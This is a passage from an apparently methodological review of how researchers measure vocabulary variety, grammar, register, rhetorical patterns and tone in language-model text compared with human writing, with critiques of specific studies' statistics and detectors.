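| MATTR | 0.8801 | 0.8812 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Maas | 0.0147 | 0.0148 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| MTLD | 214 | 255 | 40 | 5 |
| Share of words typical of assistants | 0.230% | 0.347% | 0.117 points | 0.016 points |

Variety measured by MTLD rose 19%, eight times the baseline, but a researcher who used only MATTR or Maas would have reported no change. Fitterer and colleagues conclude that the effect on variety is unclear, since a real rise should appear in all three measures. They suggest that assistants may encourage writers to replace repeated words, which could raise MTLD without affecting the other two much.

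The length of the articles could also explain the rise. After cleaning, the average article had about 286 words in 2018 and 326 in 2024. The researchers evened out the two collections by dropping articles from 2024, which did not shorten the remaining ones. With MTLD scores above 200, an article of this length often contains only one complete stretch or none, so its score depends heavily on how the program treats the remainder. Suppose an article has 86 distinct words in its first 100 and 158 in its first 200. If it ends after 100 words, its forward score is 200. If it ends after 200, the ratio is 0.79, the remainder counts as 0.75 of a stretch, and the score is 267. The longer article scores higher even though its second half repeats more words. Comparing halves from the same year cannot reveal this problem, because both halves contain articles of about the same length, but cutting every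 article to the same number of words would.

### Repeated phrases and sentence patterns

Measures based on single words miss repeated phrases. "As an AI" consists of three common words, but it occurs 110 times in the ChatGPT memoir. The most frequent three-word sequence in the Adams excerpt, "he could not", occurs 22 times.

The type-token ratio for phrases is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. Like the ratio for words, it depends on text length. In Massaro's eight-million-word collections, the ratio for four-word sequences was 0.89 in the human text and 0.69 in the model text. The sequence "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text.

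A writer can also reuse a sentence pattern with different words each time. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to count such patterns. Shaib and colleagues tag each word with its part of speech, then look for sequences of tags that recur across a collection of texts. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both have the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. They call the most frequent sequences templates, and they extracted the 100 most common from each collection, with lengths from four to eight tags.

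They had nine models summarize film reviews, medical studies and news articles, and compared the results with human summaries. For templates of six tags, the ranges across the models were:

| Task | Texts with a template: human | Texts with a template: models | Templates per 1,000 words: human | Templates per 1,000 words: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 89–100% | 40 | 41–151 |
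| Medical studies | 83% | 67–100% | 49 | 11–52 |
| News | 36% | 83–97% | 13 | 24–42 |

Shaib and colleagues report the film results as 95% of model texts against 38% of human texts. The human figure averages the human-written summaries (46%) with the reviews that the models had to summarize (29%). The human-written summaries are the better comparison because they are the same kind of text as the model output.

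Longer texts are more likely to contain at least one template, so the rate per 1,000 words is more informative. GPT-4o's film summaries contain 41 templates per 1,000 words, almost the same as the human summaries, while Llama 3 70B's contain nearly four times as many. In news summaries, every model uses templates at almost twice the human rate or more. In medicine, where reviews of evidence follow a fixed form, most of the models use fewer templates than people do. The results therefore support the claim that model text is more formulaic than human text for news summaries and some models' film summaries, but not in general.

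### Compression

File compression programs can measure repetition without a list of words or patterns. Gzip, for example, replaces a repeated string of characters with a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so a repetitive text shrinks more. Shaib and colleagues divide the original size by the compressed size, so a text that shrinks from 10,000 bytes to 4,000 has a compression ratio of 2.5. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, divide the compressed size by the original size, which gives 0.4 for the same text. A higher ratio therefore means more repetition under the first definition and less under the second.

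Compressing the words mainly detects repeated wording, while compressing the part-of-speech tags detects repeated grammar. In the film summaries, the tags had a ratio of 5.3 for the human texts and 6.1 to 6.9 for the models' texts, on Shaib and colleagues' scale. Longer collections usually compress better, so this comparison also works best with equal amounts of text. Gzip looks back only about 32,000 characters, so in a large collection it cannot detect that two distant texts share a phrase, and the order of the texts can affect the result.

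Hadad and colleagues used the continuations that Reinhart and colleagues had collected, keeping only texts of 466 to 489 words. On average, the model texts were more compressible than the human ones. GPT models had a comparatively varied vocabulary by the type-token ratio, but their text still compressed more. Hadad and colleagues attribute this to regular structure rather than repeated words. Some of the model texts were extremely compressible, possibly because they contained loops, which decoding can cause.

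Hadad and colleagues found an exception when they compared Reddit posts from before 2018 with posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The Moltbook posts were slightly less compressible than the Reddit posts at some text lengths, and the gap narrowed after about 25 sentences. Short posts leave little room for repetition, and the agents may have had prompts that encouraged a casual style.

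*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting the compression ratio, the repetition of long n-grams across texts, and Self-BLEU, which scores how much each text's wording overlaps with the other texts in the collection. The three correlate only weakly, so reporting all of them gives more information than reporting one.

### Zipf and Heaps curves

Heaps' law describes how vocabulary grows with length. If *N* is the number of running words and *V* the number of distinct words,

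*V* = *aN*^*b*

where *a* and *b* are constants for a given kind of text. Since *b* is less than 1, vocabulary grows more slowly than the text, and the type-token ratio, *aN*^(*b* − 1), falls. With *b* = 0.54, a text ten times as long has about 3.5 times as many distinct words, so its ratio is about a third of what it was.

Zipf's law describes how unevenly a text uses its vocabulary. If the words are ranked from most to least frequent, the frequency of the word at rank *r* is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ *r*^*α*. With *α* = 1, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one. A larger *α* means the most common words take up more of the text.

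Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, fitted both curves to answers by people and by GPT-3.5. The Heaps exponent *b* was 0.539 for people and 0.522 for the model, and the Zipf exponent was 1.681 for people and 1.741 for the model. Both differences point to less variety in the model's answers, but they are small. If a collection of human answers and a collection of model answers had the same length and vocabulary size, and both then grew to a thousand times that length, the human vocabulary would be only about 12% larger.

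Massaro found a much larger difference in vocabulary, and steeper Zipf curves in model text for both single words and sequences of two to four words. He fitted a straight line to the logarithms of rank and frequency, whereas Bentley and colleagues used maximum likelihood, which they consider more appropriate for ranked counts. Exponents from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same fitting method.

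Bentley and colleagues also fitted the curves to arXiv abstracts. After 2023 the Zipf exponent hardly changed, and vocabulary grew slightly faster than before. So scientists' use of AI assistants has not visibly reduced the vocabulary of abstracts as a whole.

### Variety within a text and across texts

An invented example shows how the two studies at the start of this section can both be right. Suppose each essay by a model contains 200 distinct words, of which 180 appear in every model essay and 20 appear only in that one. Each essay by a person, of the same length, contains 150 distinct words, of which 80 appear in every human essay and 70 appear only in that one. Each model essay is more varied than a human one, but ten model essays together contain only 180 + 10 × 20 = 380 distinct words, while ten human essays contain 80 + 10 × 70 = 780. Pooling texts reveals repetition that can't be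 seen in any single text, such as a model's use of the same character names in many stories.

The ChatGPT essays show some signs of such uniformity. The standard deviation of MATTR was between 1.6 and 2.1 lemmas per window within each group of 30 human essays, and between 0.6 and 0.8 within the 30 essays by each version of ChatGPT. Although the model essays were individually more varied, they differed less from one another in how varied they were. This compares 30 people with one model answering 30 times, so it can't show whether a model is more uniform than one person who writes 30 essays.

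The essays also all answer one question, while Massaro's collections cover many topics and include text from several models. He selected the human texts at random and did not match them to the model texts by topic, so a wider range of subjects could explain part of their larger vocabulary. Misspellings also add distinct words, but Massaro still found steeper curves for the model text after removing every item that occurred only once.

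Measures of variety can also miss repetition when the repeated phrases are far apart. The ChatGPT memoir, a single book, has half as many distinct words as the Adams excerpt. If the difference comes from phrases that return every few pages, a 50-word window would miss most of it. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because it has only one book on each side and Henry Adams was an unusually accomplished writer.

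A direct test would be to cut every essay to 250 words, draw 30 at random from each group, and count the distinct words in each essay and in each group's 30 essays combined. If a model's essays have more distinct words than the human essays individually but fewer when combined, the model's vocabulary is varied within each essay but uniform across essays.

Help from a language model can also make individual texts more varied while making groups of writers more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Indian and American participants wrote essays with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions raised the Indian writers' average type-token ratio towards the American level but did not change the Americans' ratio.

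*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which Sourati and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, measures differences between texts directly. They took 1,000 arXiv abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them. For each text they averaged five features into a score for writing complexity: the type-token ratio, the number of words used only once, two indices of how evenly the text uses its vocabulary, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting. The changes for two of the twelve instructions, calculated from the published variances, were:

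| Model and instruction | arXiv abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, improve grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B, improve grammar | +23% | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues summarize the effect as a statistically significant reduction of 21% to 50%, but only ten of the twelve changes above are significant reductions. The exceptions are Gemini's rephrased Reddit stories and Llama's grammar revisions of the abstracts, whose variance rose. Rewriting therefore usually makes texts more alike in complexity, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the instruction.

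Text length could explain some of the reduction. The type-token ratio and the number of words used only once depend on length, so if the rewrites were more uniform in length than the originals, their scores would also be more uniform. Repeating the calculation on equal-length passages would show how much of the effect remains.

Sourati and colleagues also tracked published abstracts, Reddit stories and local news. After ChatGPT's release, the variance of the features fell while their averages rose. The variance in arXiv abstracts was already falling before the release, and then fell faster.

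Texts can also vary in grammar. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) studied the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles from 2023–24 and from 2025, along with versions that two generations of models wrote from the headline and the first three words. The older models were base models, such as the first Llama, and the newer ones were tuned models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The researchers used a hand-built grammar of English to identify the constructions in each sentence and the lexical type of each word. A lexical type is a detailed grammatical class, such as verbs that take a noun phrase as their object, so a text can use many words but few lexical types.

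Gude and colleagues measured variety with two indices from ecology. If *p* is each construction's share of all uses in a collection, the Shannon index is −Σ *p* ln *p*, and the Simpson index, 1 − Σ *p*², is the chance that two uses drawn at random are of different constructions. With two constructions used equally often, the indices are 0.69 and 0.5. If one makes up 90% of uses, they fall to 0.33 and 0.18. The Simpson index is less sensitive to rare constructions.

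The newspaper's paragraphs hardly changed between the two periods, so they serve as a baseline. They contained a wider variety of constructions than any model's text, and the newer models had less variety than the older ones. The older models used a wider variety of lexical types than the journalists, but the newer models had lost much of that variety. The newer models avoided names and dates, which removes some constructions and lexical types along with the content. Unlike the other models, GPT-4o also wrote very few quotations.

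Gude and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning narrowed the models' range, but their comparison cannot isolate its effect because the newer models also had different training data and a different prompt. The older models continued the text, while the newer ones were instructed to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of several sentences. That instruction could have discouraged short sentences and fragments. Sentences of 15 words or fewer made up about a third of both the journalists' and the older models' text, but only 1% to 4% of the newer models' text.

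## Measuring grammar and register

Measures of variety show how wide a range of constructions a text contains, but not which ones a model prefers. To find that out, researchers count individual grammatical features, much as they count words. Many use a list that the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s to describe how registers differ.

### Biber's features and dimensions

The program pseudobibeR (Brown and Reinhart, 2024) extracts 67 features from English text. Some are simple, such as contractions, first-person pronouns and the word "because". Others are types of clause or phrase, such as the agentless passive ("the task was done") and the present participial clause ("Stuffing his mouth with cookies, Joe ran out the door").

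To find grammatical features in a text, a tagger labels each word's part of speech and a parser labels its grammatical links to other words. A program then counts the features in the labelled text and converts the counts into rates per 1,000 tokens, where a token is roughly a word. Average word length and the type-token ratio are not converted to rates.

Nouns are hundreds of times as common as split infinitives, so a sum of raw rates would depend almost entirely on nouns. Biber's method therefore standardizes each rate against a reference collection:

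*z* = (rate in the text − average rate in the collection) ÷ standard deviation in the collection

The last step combines features into dimensions. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds groups of features that rise and fall together from text to text. Each group is a factor, and a feature's loading shows how closely it follows the factor. By convention, a feature counts if its loading is above 0.35 or below −0.35:

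dimension score = sum of *z* for features with high positive loadings − sum of *z* for features with high negative loadings

The tutorial *Introduction to the mda.biber R package* applies this method to 828 student papers. On the first factor, adverbs and first-person pronouns have high positive loadings (0.70 and 0.59), while nouns and word length have high negative ones (−0.74 and −0.69). English papers average 8.7 points on this factor and biology papers −7.3. Scores within a discipline have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a gap of a few points between one human text and one model text would mean little.

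Biber's own analysis, published in 1988, produced six dimensions. *Biber analyzer*, a guide to related software, lists their names:

| Dimension | Examples of features that raise the score |
|---|---|
| 1. Involved vs. informational production | contractions, "you", verbs such as "think" |
| 2. Narrative vs. non-narrative concerns | past tense, "he" and "she" |
| 3. Explicit vs. situation-dependent reference | relative clauses with "who" or "which" |
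| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | "will", "should", "if" |
| 5. Abstract vs. non-abstract information | passives, "furthermore" |
| 6. On-line informational elaboration | "that" clauses after verbs |

"On-line" here refers to producing language in real time, as in an unscripted speech.

### A score for one short text

The tutorial includes counts for six biology papers, one of which is only 653 tokens long. We can give it a simplified narrative score by adding the *z* values for past-tense and perfect verbs ("have written") and subtracting the one for present-tense verbs. The six papers serve as the reference collection:

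| Feature | Count | Rate per 1,000 | Average of the six papers | Standard deviation | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 1 | 1.53 | 8.52 | 7.06 | −0.99 |
| Perfect | 3 | 4.59 | 5.64 | 3.68 | −0.29 |
| Present tense | 46 | 70.44 | 59.74 | 8.33 | 1.28 |

The score is −0.99 − 0.29 − 1.28 = −2.56, so the paper is much less narrative than the average of the six papers. Another paper, which has more past-tense verbs and fewer present-tense ones, scores 2.93. A full score would use more features and a much larger reference collection.

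Scores for very short texts are unreliable. In a text of 100 tokens, a single perfect verb gives a rate of 10 per 1,000 and raises the score by 2.7 points (10 ÷ 3.68), which is more than the difference between the biology paper's score and the average. Averaging the scores of many short texts can reduce the problem.

Biber based his scales mainly on British English, including texts printed in 1961, and had no emails or blogs. The word lists in *Appendix C — Linguistic Features*, partly adapted from his, still include "to-day" and "to-night". A modern text may therefore look unusual beside his averages, whoever wrote it. But when we subtract a human text's score from a model text's score, the averages cancel out, and the old texts affect the result only through the standard deviations and the choice of features for each dimension. Researchers can also run a new factor analysis on modern texts,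 but the scores won't be comparable with those from studies that use Biber's dimensions.

### The grammar of GPT-4o and Llama 3

The best-known study to apply Biber's features to language models is by Reinhart and colleagues, published in PNAS in 2025. They used 12,000 human texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave the models about 500 words from each text and compared the models' continuations with the next 500 words of the original.

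The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. The researchers dropped every text for which any model refused or gave an unusable answer, leaving 8,290 texts. As a check, they prepared a second corpus in the same way from an existing collection of American English.

All four tuned models overused the same group of features. They used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalizations, such as "destruction" and "development", at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The results for GPT-4o were:

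| Feature | Example | Multiple of the human rate | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "evading Show's heavy blows" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clauses as subject | "the dog that bit me" | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalizations | "pollution" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "sand and gravel" | 1.9 | 0.81 |

Cohen's *d* is the average difference divided by a standard deviation, so it measures the difference relative to the variation between texts. By this measure, nominalizations separate GPT-4o from people more clearly than "that" clauses do, even though their ratio is smaller.

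GPT-4o also used agentless passives at about half the human rate. Other differences from human writing varied by developer. Both GPT-4o models joined clauses with "and" less often than people did, while every version of Llama 3 did it more often. The GPT-4o models also overused words such as "barely" and "nearly", which the Llama models underused.

A high rate of participial clauses can make a dimension score misleading. These clauses count towards the narrative score on Biber's 1988 scale, so GPT-4o's frequent use of them would raise that score even for a news analysis or an academic paper that contains no story. Individual features are therefore worth reporting alongside the dimensions.

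The two base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. Their vocabulary was also closer to people's than that of the tuned models, apart from odd cases such as "Deborah" that came from repetition. Tuned models used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts. Model size made little difference, as Llama 3 70B wrote much like the 8B version.

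The researchers also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify which of seven sources produced a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model. It mistook only 4.2% of model texts for human ones and 9.8% of human texts for model ones. A simpler classifier that compared human text with text from a single model was about 75% accurate for the base models and much more accurate for the tuned ones.

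These results are good evidence that the tuned versions of Llama 3 write less like people than the base versions do, but they don't fully isolate the effect of tuning, because the prompts differed too. The base models received only the passage, while the tuned models were also instructed to match its style, tone and diction and to write exactly 500 words.

### Evidence from other models and prompts

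GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and current models may write differently. *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the findings hold more widely by counting Biber's features in 467,985 texts from RAID, a corpus for testing detectors of AI-generated text. RAID covers eight genres, from recipes to abstracts, and 11 models under four decoding settings. Unlike in the earlier study, the prompts gave the models only a title and did not ask them to imitate anyone.

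Averaged over all the models, the five most overused features were "that" clauses as subject, contractions, past participial clauses after a noun ("the solution produced by this process"), nominalizations, and "which" clauses that comment on a whole sentence. Rallapalli and colleagues conclude that most of the features Reinhart and colleagues found are also among the most overused in RAID. But only "that" clauses and nominalizations are in the top five, which leaves out present participial clauses, the most striking feature of GPT-4o's style.

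The five most underused features included "although" and "though", phrases such as "in which", and sentence openings such as "well" and "anyway". All five are rare in human text, at 0.2 to 1.2 per 1,000 words, so small changes in the counts affect their ratios more.

RAID's models range from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4, so they are even older than those in the earlier study. The RAID analysis extends the findings to other prompts and genres but not to newer models. The Economist's experiment gives some evidence that the findings apply to current assistants, since its journalists also found too many nouns made from verbs. A later section covers a benchmark from Charles University in Prague that also compares models by register.

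Rallapalli and colleagues also averaged the features within each genre, separately for people and for each model. The averages grouped mainly by genre. A model's recipes, for example, resembled human recipes more than they resembled the same model's news articles. This result is compatible with Reinhart and colleagues' argument that models fail to adapt to genre as people do. Suppose people use 5 nominalizations per 1,000 words in fiction and 40 in abstracts, while a model uses 10 and 60. The model distinguishes the two genres, but it uses twice as many nominalizations in fiction as people do.

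The choice of model usually affected grammar more than the decoding setting did, though decoding noticeably affected some older models, such as GPT-2.

The type-token ratio was the most useful feature for telling human texts from model texts in RAID. Its average was similar for both, but human ratios varied less. Differences in text length could explain part of the models' wider spread. The prompts set no length, and Brown and Reinhart's program uses the ordinary, length-dependent type-token ratio if the shortest document has fewer than 200 tokens. In that case, models that wrote both very short and very long texts would have widely scattered ratios.

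### Tagger errors and overlapping features

Two studies can use the same name for a feature but count different things. According to *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, most researchers cannot get the tagger used in Biber's 1988 study, though he published detailed descriptions of how it worked. Other programs follow those descriptions with their own adjustments. For example, the definitions in *Appendix C* do not count "soon" as a time adverb when "as" follows it, but a program that looks only for the word "soon" would count it in "as soon as".

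Feature names can also be misleading. Brown and Reinhart's documentation defines "'that' clauses as subject" as relative clauses in which "that" is the subject, as in "the dog that bit me", rather than clauses that are themselves the subject, as in "That he left surprised me". Their program recognizes nominalizations by endings such as "-tion" and "-ment", so it misses "arrival" and "growth".

Errors distort the comparison most when they are more common in one kind of text than the other. Brown and Reinhart warn that unusual spelling and punctuation make the counts unreliable. Human blogs and transcripts contain more of both than model text does. If a program finds 90% of the participial clauses in model text but only 70% of those in human text, the model will appear to use them 1.3 times as often even if the true rates are equal. A difference that size could explain a ratio of 1.2, but not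 GPT-4o's ratio of 5.3.

A single habit can also affect several features. In the first section's example, changing "we moved the meeting" to "the postponement of the meeting" would produce four differences in a table of features: more nominalizations, more prepositions, longer words and fewer first-person pronouns. A long list of significant features is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Dimension scores group related features, but they still add up the *z* value of each one, so one habit can still be counted several times.

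### Parsing with a full grammar

A full grammar of English distinguishes far more constructions than Biber's list and, unlike the part-of-speech sequences in the previous section, shows how the words of a sentence combine into phrases. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) uses the English Resource Grammar, which linguists have developed by hand over many years. This grammar follows Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar, a theory in which one word in each phrase, the head, determines what can accompany it.

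The grammar contains 298 types of construction and 1,398 lexical types, the detailed word classes from the previous section. For example, the noun "law" belongs to one lexical type in "the law changed" and to another in "there is a law that...", where a clause completes its meaning. Zamaraeva and colleagues found the second use only in the human texts. A word count would not have shown this difference, because the models also used "law".

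As in Gude and colleagues' study, models wrote their own versions of opening paragraphs from the New York Times. The articles dated from October 2023 to January 2024, and the six models included four sizes of the first Llama. In samples of 25,000 sentences, some of the differences were:

| Construction | Human | Average of the models | Models ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participial clause | 1,736 | 1,116 | 0.64 |
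| Nouns joined without an article ("author and commentator") | 311 | 117 | 0.38 |
| Adjectives joined together ("emotional and spiritual") | 390 | 625 | 1.60 |
| Relative clause | 4,929 | 6,721 | 1.36 |
| Subject with its verb phrase | 17,850 | 27,753 | 1.55 |

The rows for joined nouns and adjectives show the benefit of finer categories. Biber's list groups both under phrasal coordination. Adding them together here gives similar totals, 701 for people and 742 for the models, even though the models used one construction much less than people and the other much more.

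The models also used fewer participial clauses than people, whereas Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models used more. The type of model probably explains much of the difference. The first Llama was a base model, and the base versions of Llama 3 also lacked the tuned models' strong preference for these clauses. The register differs too, since the opening paragraph of a news article has to fit a lot of information into a few sentences.

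The result also depends on the unit of comparison. Per sentence, the models used 36% more relative clauses than the journalists, but also 55% more combinations of a subject and a verb phrase. For every 100 such combinations, the journalists used 28 relative clauses and the models used 24. The models therefore had more relative clauses per sentence mainly because they had more clauses overall.

None of the differences in frequent constructions remained statistically significant after Zamaraeva and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, partly because they had only nine datasets. The grammar fails to analyse about 6% of well-edited English. If its failure rate differs between human and model sentences, leaving out the failed sentences will bias the comparison.

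The study also compared 12 journalists with one another and found that they differed more from each other than from the models, which hardly differed among themselves. Zamaraeva and colleagues interpret a model as a kind of average writer. Subject matter could produce the same result, though, because a sports reporter and a food critic write about different things, while each model's text covers the whole newspaper. Comparing each journalist with the models' versions of that journalist's own articles would remove this problem.

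### Counting "not X but Y"

Some of the habits that readers notice most are rhetorical patterns, which neither Biber's list nor a grammar identifies directly. One example is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." A program can search for "not" followed by "but", or for a negative sentence followed by a positive one, but this search can fail in two ways.

A narrow search, such as one for "it's not" followed by "it's", finds few irrelevant sentences but misses most variants. A broad search for "not" and "but" in the same sentence finds more variants, but also ordinary contrasts such as "She did not call, but she wrote." Researchers describe this trade-off using precision, the share of matches that are genuine, and recall, the share of genuine cases that the search finds.

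*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) reports the precision and recall of a detector for this pattern in Italian. Epanorthosis is the classical name for returning to a statement to correct it, often with something stronger. Two people labelled 206 passages of about 150 words by hand. They agreed on only 66% of the candidate cases before settling their differences, so even careful readers find the pattern hard to define. The detector made 51 matches, of which 23 were genuine, and missed another 21 cases, giving a precision of 45% and a recall of 52%.

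The detector's precision was 82% on model text but only 17% on human text, because the human writers mostly used "not" and "but" for ordinary contrast. If it reported 10 cases per 10,000 words in each, about 8 of the model cases would be genuine but fewer than 2 of the human ones, an almost fivefold difference despite the equal counts.

### Epanorthosis in different genres

Boggia then used an English version of the detector to compare human texts with texts by three sizes of Claude. This is the study of a related device that an earlier section mentioned alongside Graphite's figures. The rates per 10,000 words were:

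| Genre | Human | Claude | Claude ÷ human | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

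The models used the pattern about twice as often as people did in speeches, but about a fifth as often in informal answers. The overuse in speeches came from the two larger models, which used it 37 and 46 times per 10,000 words, while the smallest matched the human rate. Boggia argues that models use the pattern in the wrong places rather than overusing it everywhere.

The evidence for this is still weak. Boggia ran seven tests, and neither of the two notable results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The models' informal answers were only 21 passages of a few hundred words each, so their rate probably reflects about one match. The human speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson, Theodore Roosevelt and others, so some of the difference between human and model speeches could come from changes in public speaking since their time.

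Boggia did not validate the English version of the detector separately, and its errors could change these results further. If its precision were the same as in Italian, the corrected rates in informal answers would be about 1.1 for the models and 1.4 for people, and most of the models' underuse would disappear. In speeches, the corrected rates would be about 27 and 2.5, a much larger overuse than the table shows. These figures are rough, since precision probably also varies by genre, but they make the overuse in speeches more credible than the underuse in answers.

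### Attempts to reduce the pattern

Boggia also tried several ways to make models use the pattern less in Italian speeches, promotional texts and essays. The simplest was to add one line to the prompt asking for affirmative phrasing. With that line, the Claude models' rate fell from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in essays. In promotional texts the fall was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

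Other methods gave these overall rates:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Write six versions and keep the one with the fewest matches | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewrite the draft in affirmative phrasing | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Train on pairs of preferred and rejected texts | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Train on plain texts only | 75.4 | 1.7 |

The two training methods used an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can attach to a model. The model in the last row was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Boggia could also adjust the adapter's strength. At three-quarters strength, the rate in essays was 12.3, almost the same as the human reference rate of 12. But the effect was uneven. At a quarter of full strength, the rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0.

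These tests used small samples, and they used the same kind of detector to define the problem and to measure the improvement. Choosing the version with the fewest matches is bound to lower the count. A model could also switch to "less X than Y" or another construction that the detector doesn't cover. Boggia did not measure whether the revised texts kept their meaning, although the trained model's outputs seemed coherent on inspection.

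Boggia recommends reducing the pattern to the human rate for each genre instead of removing it. That requires a reliable human rate, but the Italian figure for essays comes from one author, the eighteenth-century writer Cesare Beccaria. The detector finds 12 matches per 10,000 words in his prose. If only 17% of those are genuine, his true rate is about 2 per 10,000. A model with the same measured rate would have about 10 genuine cases per 10,000 words, so it would still use the pattern roughly five times as often as he did.

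## Measuring tone

Tone is harder to count than words or clauses because it combines several qualities that can vary separately. Suppose a housing office writes, "We're so sorry about your cold flat, and we will definitely have the heating back on by Friday." The subject is unpleasant, but the sentence is apologetic, friendly and firm. A single score for positive or negative tone would miss most of this, so it helps to measure each part separately:

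| Part of tone | What it covers | Examples of what to count |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | whether the text is positive or negative overall | "good", "cold" |
| Specific emotions | which feelings it expresses | admiration, anger, regret |
| Certainty | how sure the writer sounds | hedges such as "may" and "usually"; firm words such as "definitely" |
| Warmth | how the writer treats the reader | thanks, apologies, "you" |
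| Emphasis | how strongly the writer puts things | "so", "absolutely", exclamation marks |

Some earlier measures overlap with these parts. Biber's involved dimension includes "you", for example, and Graphite's counts of intensifiers measure emphasis.

### Word lists

The simplest way to measure tone is to count words from a list sorted into categories. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), the best-known program of this kind, reports what percentage of a text's words fall into each category, such as positive emotion. *Sentiment analysis*, a guide from the German social-science institute GESIS, covers four English tools. Three combine a word list with rules about sentence structure, and one uses only a list. Their designers optimized them for short social-media posts.

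A word list without rules for negation scores "the repair was not good" the same as "the repair was good". This distorts a comparison if one side uses more negation, and *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found more negation in GPT-3.5's paraphrases of scientific passages than in the originals. Such a list also counts "failure" as negative in sentences like "This is not a failure. It is an opportunity", although the writer is denying the failure.

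Counting emotion words can also give a wrong measure of tone when the words have technical meanings. A "positive" test result can be bad news, and "standard error" is a statistical term that doesn't refer to a mistake. *Academic discourse on ChatGPT in social sciences* counted words associated with eight emotions in 1,227 abstracts. Words associated with trust occurred about 8,400 times, more than twice as often as those for any other emotion. The study suggests that this may reflect a positive and confident view of ChatGPT.

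The 8,400 trust words counted in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* come to nearly seven per abstract, and ordinary academic vocabulary seems a likelier explanation than trust in ChatGPT. The words include "confirm" and "support", which researchers use to report results on any subject. Counting the same words in abstracts about other subjects would show how much of the apparent trust relates to ChatGPT. It helps to check which words contribute most to a difference in tone and to read some of them in context.

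### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on examples that people have labelled can take the surrounding words into account. Many emotion classifiers were trained on GoEmotions, which *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as 58,009 English Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Such a classifier gives each sentence a probability for every label. The researcher then counts a sentence as admiring, for example, if its probability of admiration exceeds a chosen threshold.

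Classifiers make a lot of mistakes even under favourable conditions. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports 66% accuracy for one emotion classifier on a test set balanced across six emotions. Accuracy may be even lower in a register that the classifier wasn't trained on. *AI in Mental Health* (2025) measured the tone of models' answers to questions about depression, anxiety and stress, using one classifier trained on tweets and another on the Reddit comments. People who mention anxiety in a tweet are often describing their own, so a classifier trained on tweets may label a calm explanation of anxiety as anxious.

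Classifiers can also miss aspects of tone that they have no category for. In *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026) ran a GoEmotions classifier on an academic sentence that contained the hedges "at least" and "usually". The classifier rated the sentence 97% neutral because it has no category for hedging, which a word list measures better.

### Language models as judges

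Researchers can also ask a language model to rate a text, for instance by scoring a letter's warmth from 1 to 5. *Granularity paradox* used GPT-5 to label posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. For each post, the model chose one emotion from a fixed list and briefly justified the choice. This method needs no labelled examples and handles negation better than a simple word list does. The main worry is that a model's ratings may be biased towards text like its own.

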